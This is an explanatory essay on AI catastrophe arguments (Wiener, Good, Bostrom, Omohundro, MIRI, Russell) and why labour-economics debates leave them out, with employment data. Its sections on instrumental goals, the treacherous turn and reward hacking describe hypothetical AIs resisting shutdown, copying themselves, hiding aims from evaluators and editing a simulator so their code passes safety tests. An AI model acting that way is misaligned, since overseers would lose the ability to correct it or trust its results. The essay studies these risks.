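# AI Catastrophe Scenarios and Their Place in Debates About Work

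## Two fears about AI: catastrophe and lost work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human intelligence, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Many people fear that AI will do their jobs more cheaply than they can, and that this will lead to unemployment, lower wages and wider inequality. Others, including some of the people who build AI systems, fear that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. This second fear concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to shape its future.

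Debates about AI and employment usually include only a sentence, if that, on the fear of catastrophe before moving on to jobs and wages. People began to treat the two fears separately only after both had been raised. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, two of the first mathematicians to warn that machines might escape human control, also expected machines to put people out of work.

### Two stories of catastrophe

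The catastrophe comes in two versions. In one, an AI pursues a harmful goal of its own, which formed while engineers were building or training the system and differs from anything they wanted. In the other, the AI does what someone told it to do, but the goal it was given leaves out something that person cares about, so carrying it out literally does harm. Researchers call such a goal a misspecified objective. Misalignment is the broader term for any difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want, whatever the cause.

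Both versions are much older than computers. Frankenstein's monster turns on its maker for its own reasons. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. Any human listener would have understood that he didn't mean food. The sorcerer's apprentice has a different problem. He enchants a broom to carry water, which is a reasonable request, but he doesn't know the spell that stops it, and the house floods. The equivalent problem with AI is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter to them.

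The Midas story shows why the wording of a goal matters, and the apprentice story shows why a bad goal need not be fatal if someone can still intervene. The modern scenarios require both a badly worded goal and no one able to intervene. They also rely on instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other aim.

### From Wiener to the paperclip maximiser

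Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His first warning was about work. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he told the head of the American car workers' union that cheap computing machines would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years, and had already refused to advise a large company that wanted such machines. He suggested that the union could enter the business itself and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the ideas behind the machines altogether, and he offered to back either course.

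His second warning was about control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with programs that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play, they could beat their programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand whatever such a machine does, but warned that this might be too late. To stop a machine in time, an operator needs to be able to intervene and to know that something is going wrong, and a machine that works much faster than its operator can finish before the operator knows. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

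In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a government uses simulated war games to train a machine for nuclear war, but the scoring rules do not match what the country wants, so the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed. Researchers now call this second pattern reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A machine that acts quickly and irreversibly could cause either failure without being more intelligent than people in general.

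Good, a British mathematician who later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, introduced the idea of machines more intelligent than people into this debate. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) linked the two fears. He argued that once a machine can design a better machine, people will hand all the problems of science to machines and will no longer need to work. Whether this leads to Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" will, he wrote, depend on how the machines handle the problem. Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and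 the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Superintelligence is the usual word today for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the most famous illustration, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

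Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser twice in the same paper, first to show that an artificial mind could have a goal no human would share, and later as the result of well-meaning programmers making "a big mistake" in the design. The example therefore belongs to both catastrophe stories, though readers often take it as a tale about a foolish order. The programmers misspecify the objective, and the running machine then pursues it as its own goal, in whatever sense a machine can have goals. More sensible goals may have the same problem. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is told to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and could do so by rearranging faces.

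Bostrom accepted the objection that a superintelligence could work out what people had meant, and he proposed using it to find the real intention behind a request. But it would do so only if its top goal already gave it a reason to, which is why he put so much weight on the choice of that goal.

Good and Bostrom both favored building superintelligent machines soon. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 2003, Bostrom thought the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers.

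### How economists study automation

Wiener's forecast to Reuther was half right. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, but overall unemployment did not rise to match. The model economists now use for automation was built to explain outcomes like this.

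Some economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A translator, for example, drafts text, checks terminology, and deals with clients. A new machine rarely takes over the whole bundle. *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (Naudé, 2019), a survey of the economics of AI, notes that automation affects people's tasks and not necessarily their jobs. Economists call it displacement when workers lose tasks to a machine, and reinstatement when new tasks appear that employers need people to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo discuss both effects in *Automation and New Tasks: How Technology Displaces and Reinstates Labor* (2019), which recent work such as *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites.

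A third force works through prices. Automation makes the product cheaper, customers buy more of it, and producers need more of whatever human work remains. Suppose an agency employs ten translators who each translate ten pages a day, and software that writes a first draft doubles that to twenty. With the same software, the agency needs five translators if customers still want 100 pages a day, but fifteen if the lower price attracts enough new business for 300.

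More generally, suppose output per worker rises by a factor *a*, labour is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Employment is then multiplied by *a* to the power (*e* − 1). With *a* = 2, an elasticity of 0.5 leaves about seven of the ten translators, 1 leaves all ten, and 1.5 raises the number to about fourteen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise says that higher productivity in an occupation can cut employment or raise it, depending partly on how elastic demand is.

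Reinstatement also adds jobs. If the agency hires two people to vet machine drafts of legal contracts, a service that was previously too expensive to sell, then even in the bad case it employs seven people instead of five. Wages depend on the balance of these forces. Displacement lowers pay by leaving more workers competing for fewer tasks, while new tasks and growing sales raise it.

History offers examples of both job creation and job loss. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, which is reinstatement on a very large scale. He also recalls that the wages and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply in the early nineteenth century once the mechanised loom spread. His stylised modern example is a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but three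 people lose their jobs because shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries when the tills are automatic.

AI can also raise the value of the worker who uses it, which economists call augmentation. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a field study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity, and novices gained much more than experienced staff. But augmentation does not guarantee jobs. Firms may get the same work from a smaller junior team, or keep the team and do more with it.

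The model is less reassuring if a machine can do nearly everything. In the translation example, demand saves jobs only because each page still needs some human work. If the software does every task, even a tenfold rise in sales creates no jobs for translators. New tasks don't help either if machines learn them faster than people do. Displaced workers would then have "nothing to switch to", as the economist Anton Korinek says in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. People disagree about how near AI is to that point. One measure is GDPval, an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks that take about seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 per cent of the time. However, GDPval tests individual tasks, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do a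 whole job.

### What the employment data show so far

The most-discussed evidence comes from payrolls. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford use monthly records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees and rank occupations by how much generative AI such as ChatGPT could affect their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the decline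 occurred in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. The researchers call these findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates generative AI, and national surveys show it less strongly.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of damage in the official household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but do not count as unemployed made no difference. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who hoped to write software but now serves coffee is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation without being counted as unemployed. According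 to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 5.6 per cent of recent graduates were out of work in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 per cent were in the wider category of the underemployed, though the level alone does not show whether AI raised it.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu also find some link between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do from home. The Stanford authors answer that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, and that it has kept widening. This weakens Deming's explanation but doesn't show that AI is the cause.

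Newer figures from other countries are mixed on whether AI is reducing work for young people. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that, according to an indicator the German ifo Institute published on 9 November 2026, full-time employment at ages 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI has dropped 14 per cent since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Infobae also cites an analysis by Eurofound, a European Union agency, which found that hiring in occupations with heavy AI use had slowed about equally for the young and for people in their thirties and forties. In Canada, youth hiring rates fell further in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs most open to replacement, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

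Close to half of American workers were already using AI at work, according to surveys from 2024 and 2025 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, asked more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries how their staff numbers had changed. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that among those using AI, 11 per cent had cut staff in the past year and 39 per cent had added some. Only 9 per cent of those that made cuts said AI played the main role in the decision. These figures make a wave of hidden dismissals hard to believe, but they do not show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may simply be more likely to buy AI.

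### Separate debates

The two fears were already becoming distinct in the 1960s. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) sorted the worries of *Fortune*'s readers into three. The first was unemployment, a worry he thought the magazine had put to rest. The second was that machines would become so intelligent that they would push people into an inferior role. The third was that people would hand important decisions to computers because the answers looked so neat. This third worry resembles the modern idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden takeover.

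Bostrom called the ethics of superintelligence "quite distinct" from the problems of existing automation, and most economists also treated the two subjects as separate. Naudé observed in 2019 that economists had hardly engaged with the longer-term danger. He discussed it himself and thought neither mass unemployment nor superintelligence was imminent, partly because he believed that AI progress was slowing, a belief that now looks wrong. Tawil sorts participants in today's labour debate by how large an effect on work they expect and whether they think workers will gain or lose, two criteria that leave out extinction.

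A practical reason for this is that officials can count jobs and wages, while the risk of extinction is a matter of lives and probability, which payroll data don't cover. Governments can compare lives with money by using the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. It is unclear whether anyone can sensibly apply this value to the whole of humanity. But the same companies, and often the same research, produce both the AI that drafts a junior analyst's reports and the AI that people fear losing control of. Should a parliament, a union or a company board consider the possibility that AI destroys humanity when it deliberates about what AI will do to work?

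## The case that advanced AI could destroy humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known recent version of the case as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their view the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts it. The reasoning is older than the book and rests on four premises:

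1. AI may become more capable than people.
2. The methods companies use to train AI do not reliably give it the goal they intend.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People cannot easily correct a system that is more capable than they are.

An advanced AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone, because people could interfere with its goal and because it could use the matter and energy in them, and in everything they live on, for something else.

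### Machines more capable than people

MIRI's online essay *The Problem* gives several reasons to think that AI progress will not stop at human ability. One is that Go programs went, within about a year, from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and, without seeing any human games, became far better than any human player in three days. Another reason is that AI hardware is faster than the brain and easier to expand. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. AI can also help to improve AI, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

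Go is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times, learning at the end of each game who won. Nobody can run a company or a vaccine trial a million times in a week to find out which decisions were right. Go is therefore good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will pass it in work without a clear score. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to combine skills far above and far below human level. But for the premise to hold, it would be enough for an AI to be better than people at the things that decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

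### Intelligence does not determine goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence does not bring with it the good intentions that would make a very capable machine harmless. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake, could be paired in principle with almost any degree of intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is equally useful for curing a disease and for counting the grains of sand on a beach. MIRI counts an AI as goal-directed if it keeps changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels or desires anything.

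Some philosophers think that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom allowed that this may be so, but a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such truths. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

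The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, stresses how much depends on the words "could be". Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that they govern everything else it does. In 2012 he also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one with human values. That was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. But today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it is far from obvious that a machine obsessed with pi would be easier to build.

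### How training can produce the wrong goal

Engineers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write a goal into it, and they can't tell from the numbers why it behaves as it does. MIRI describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. An assistant whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to win their approval will act alike when helping is the best way to win approval, but differently when flattery or concealment would win more of it.

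In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained why a small difference of this kind might become a large one. Humans evolved a taste for sugary and fatty foods, which led their ancestors to eat well. Later, technology gave people new ways to satisfy the same taste, such as Oreos and Doritos, that did them no good. Similarly, he expects that an AI that is helpful today probably won't stay helpful once it has a much wider range of options.

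*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a LessWrong post, objects that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A dog breeder can look at the puppies, select for temperament and change course when something goes wrong, whereas no one oversees natural selection. Breeders also end up with traits they didn't intend, such as bad hips, so the better analogy doesn't make training safe, but it does make failure look less certain than the book's title suggests.

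Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI on human writing will give it human values. In the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", and that whatever makes an AI seem friendly in training will probably not make it deeply friendly. In a further supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they grant that human concepts may be tangled up somehow in an AI's drives, but deny that a jumble of them adds up to a good set. These arguments show that an AI's friendliness might be shallow, but not that it must be. Decent behavior across a great variety of unfamiliar situations is at least some evidence that it isn't.

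Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell it is being tested. A system whose goals differed from its developers' would have a reason to behave well while observed and to stop once people could no longer restrain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this a treacherous turn. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, ineptly, about when to lie. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment is evidence that tests can miss a hidden aim, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training creates one. MIRI adds that penalising every suspicious thought developers can detect may only make such thoughts harder to detect.

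### Why so many goals lead to the same behaviour

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, made the original case for instrumental goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example, which he also used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it has reason to avoid plans that end with someone turning it off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will unplug it first. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent would gain it 90 wins on average, so a robot that can calculate this has reason to do so even if it doesn't fear death.

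By the same calculation, the robot should acquire more computers, which would help it find better moves, and copy itself onto other machines. It should also prevent anyone from changing its goal. If its owner made it play draughts instead, it would win fewer games of chess, and its current goal is to win at chess. Omohundro concluded that, without very careful design, such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He admitted that much depends on the exact form of the goal. If the robot's goal is to maximise the number in its internal counter of games won, it can increase the number without playing.

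Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources all help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A modest goal does not rule this out. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish the job and then use extra resources to check the count, and then to check that the first check was right. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI never has a reason to stop if nothing else is worth doing and using resources sacrifices nothing it values. If each check does use up something it values, it stops fairly soon.

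The thesis applies to good goals too. Todd points out in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that an AI built to make scientific discoveries will make more of them if nobody switches it off. Bostrom was more careful than Omohundro about the thesis's limits. An agent without cheap technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort. Software that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any one copy and much more on the copies sharing its goal.

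*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that real chess programs do none of this. A chess program searches through positions on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Pulling the plug is not a position on the board, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to resist it. This is right about chess programs. Even Stockfish, the strongest of them and MIRI's model of relentless goal-directed behaviour, does nothing to stop someone from closing it.

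The premise therefore needs a system that plans in the wider world and whose picture of that world includes its own off switch. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build such a system because long and difficult work requires one. A system that can run an engineering project for months has to anticipate obstacles, find ways round them and carry on. If the goal is to push a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. On this argument, the ability that would make such an AI worth employing also makes it dangerous.

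### When carrying out an order does the damage

A chosen goal can also do terrible harm if it is misspecified, even if training works perfectly and the system pursues exactly what it was given. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens. In their model, people value several features of the world, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and a robot receives an objective that includes only some of them. The omitted features are useful to the robot only as a source of resources for the features that were included.

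In a simpler case, a community has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*. The order is to produce as much *x* as possible, and it omits *y*. How bad that is depends on how people's welfare responds when *y* runs short. The table compares a case in which welfare is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, with one in which it is √*x* + √*y*.

| Units of *x* and *y* | Welfare as ln *x* + ln *y* | Welfare as √*x* + √*y* |
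|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 7.82 | 14.14 |
| 60 and 40 | 7.78 | 14.07 |
| 90 and 10 | 6.80 | 12.65 |
| 99 and 1 | 4.60 | 10.95 |
| 99.99 and 0.01 | 0.00 | 10.10 |
| 100 and 0 | falls without limit | 10.00 |

With logarithms, every halving of *y* lowers welfare by about 0.69, however little *y* is left, while the extra *x* is worth less and less. This describes goods that people can't do without, such as food or breathable air, reasonably well. With square roots, *x* can largely make up for *y*, and the worst possible result is a loss of about 29 per cent. That would be bad but not catastrophic, and plenty of ordinary policies have done worse.

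Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem with a similar condition. Optimising an incomplete objective leaves people arbitrarily badly off if, loosely, moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted feature can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh every gain. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Overall value rises at first, so early results can be misleading, but it then levels off and falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose.

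Disaster requires both that the omitted feature is essential and that nobody steps in. Someone who stops the process at 60 and 40 in the table has lost almost nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the objective to name what currently matters most to them, provided the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than they can respond, or obstruct the updates. A robot that left every unnamed feature as it was would also be safe, though it is hard to protect many features that nobody has written down.

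Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an order to a sufficiently capable AI is close to certain to omit something essential if the objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. In their example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent AI could not have done this. Designers can forbid this trick once they have seen it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

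Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is *D* divided by *p*, where *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and *p* is the greatest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, the baseline for an arbitrary goal is 0.001, and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 4 bits. The objective must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a large but not impossible amount. The researchers reach much larger figures because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most proved unattainable.

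Their main theorem also treats the value of each outcome as independent, so a system that learns one outcome is terrible cannot infer anything about similar ones. In practice, someone who knows that flooding a house is bad can infer that flooding the house next door is bad too. The researchers extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the difficulty remains, but they leave for later work the richer kinds of generalisation that language models are good at. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and they prove that a system with suitably limited capability can do better than having no AI.

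### What each story of catastrophe requires

The scenario in which an AI pursues a goal of its own requires all four premises. It couldn't begin if training reliably produced the intended goal, and it would end early if people could always correct the system. The scenario in which an AI carries out a ruinous order assumes that training succeeds, so that the system really pursues the objective it was given. It requires an objective that omits something essential, rather than a training failure.

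It also doesn't require superintelligence if the harm is local, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The order could cause human extinction, rather than bankrupt a factory, only if it went to a system powerful enough to affect everyone. That system would also have to either act too fast for anyone to intervene or have the instrumental reasons to prevent intervention that Omohundro described.

MIRI thinks the second story, in which developers give an AI the wrong goal, gets too much attention. Its essay compares this problem, which researchers call outer alignment, to a wish that goes wrong. It compares the problem of installing a chosen goal at all, called inner alignment, to summoning a demon that won't obey. MIRI argues that developers can't yet make even a foolish wish, because they are far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose. If so, better-worded objectives would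 do little good until someone can check which goal a system has learned.

### Wouldn't it understand what we meant?

Understanding an intention does not imply adopting it. This is the reply to the most common objection to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world could not misread a simple request. A tax adviser may know precisely what parliament meant to tax and use that knowledge to find a loophole. People understand that evolution selected them for leaving descendants, but they still use contraception.

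The reply is correct, and Bostrom gave a version of it in 2003, but the objection has become stronger since then. Companies now train models to do what users mean, and the models mostly do. A chatbot asked to shorten an essay does not return an empty page. If a system's goal really is to do what people intend, its intelligence helps them, and many of the old examples are less convincing.

The remaining problem is getting that goal into the system. Training rewards whatever raises the score, even if the system understands that the score doesn't capture what its designers want. The designers of the imaginary recommender knew that community well-being mattered but left it out of the objective, and a more perceptive recommender trained on the same two numbers would have been no better. The objection therefore defeats the version of the catastrophe that depends on a machine too literal-minded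 to understand what its designers meant, but it is much weaker against the version that depends on training.

### Couldn't people switch it off?

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that audience members at his lectures used to stand up and shout at him for claiming that a chess robot would resist shutdown. People switch off computers all the time, but those who share his view reply that this works only when the system cannot foresee the shutdown or do anything about it. A capable system could hide its intentions until shutdown was no longer possible, or copy itself to machines its owners don't control.

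In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed keeping the off switch working by designing machines to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Suppose such a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of having a value of 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of having a value of −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets her decide, and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is 6. The machine does best by leaving her in control of the switch, because her decision reflects information that it lacks.

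This result is fragile in two ways. If the machine is already certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. The advantage of waiting also shrinks if she makes mistakes, and once she chooses wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the machine does better, by its own estimate, to ignore her. A very capable system might be confident in its own judgement and estimate that hers is poor. Developers would also have to build a machine with the right aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, class the off switch as an alignment problem because it works only if the system values shutdown as people do or is at least indifferent to it. The proposal gives training a better target, but the premise about training still applies.

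The remaining disagreement is over whether people would get a second chance. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures keeping up with threats, as they have with earlier technologies, and no one gaining a lasting lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that guaranteeing it would mean writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

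Yampolskiy sets a very high standard, since people accept many dangerous technologies without a permanent guarantee of safety. A weakness of LeCun's precedents is that in every one, the first failure left people alive and in charge, able to build the countermeasure. MIRI argues that superintelligence would be different because developers would have to succeed on the first critical try, using methods that have always relied on failing and trying again.

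## The case for leaving catastrophe out of labour debates

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a joint warning about what AI could do to the economy. They wrote about jobs and living standards and did not mention extinction. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek, and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that analyses AI's potential risks.

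### What the economists wrote

The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*. The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They think this could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. The statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, though "risks, including" could be read to cover it, as could "guardrails", which could mean either a training levy or a guaranteed off switch, among other things.

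The organisers probably left catastrophe out because they wanted as many signatures as possible. They can't have overlooked the subject, since Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) had listed safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists the previous year, next to growth and income distribution, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributes the broad support to a text that was "tight and vague", and reports nearly 2,000 signatories within days. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that people could lose control of it, and Yann LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep up. It is hard to imagine a paragraph about extinction that both men would sign, although both could sign one about jobs.

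John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected even to the short text, saying that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine.

Tawil's map of the debate about AI and jobs for the Carnegie Endowment has the same gap. He divides the participants into three camps: the alarmed expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within about ten years, the patient expect the change to take decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. He comes closest to discussing loss of control in an endnote, where he writes that many workers displaced during the Industrial Revolution turned to radical politics and that some people fear AI will bring "even worse disempowerment". He recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and training, because they would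 be useful whichever camp is right.

People in the alarmed camp believe that AI will soon do most white-collar tasks, and some add that it may speed up its own development. The case for catastrophe starts from much the same belief, so leaving catastrophe out is odd in that respect. Tawil considers only what the belief implies for wages and unemployment. There are at least four reasons for stopping there, and a person could reject one and still accept another.

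### The scenarios are remote or confused

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument against planning around superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but slowly, while people remained in charge of them.

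Their argument about the economy rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model does little to shorten it. Tawil mentions that factories took more than forty years to redesign their floors to make the most of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor give a recent example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

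They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because intelligence is not a single scale on which one can place a mouse, a person and a machine. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people gain from their tools, including AI. They doubt that many real tasks resemble chess, where computation lets machines far outperform humans. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with human goals, and that such control isn't especially hard.

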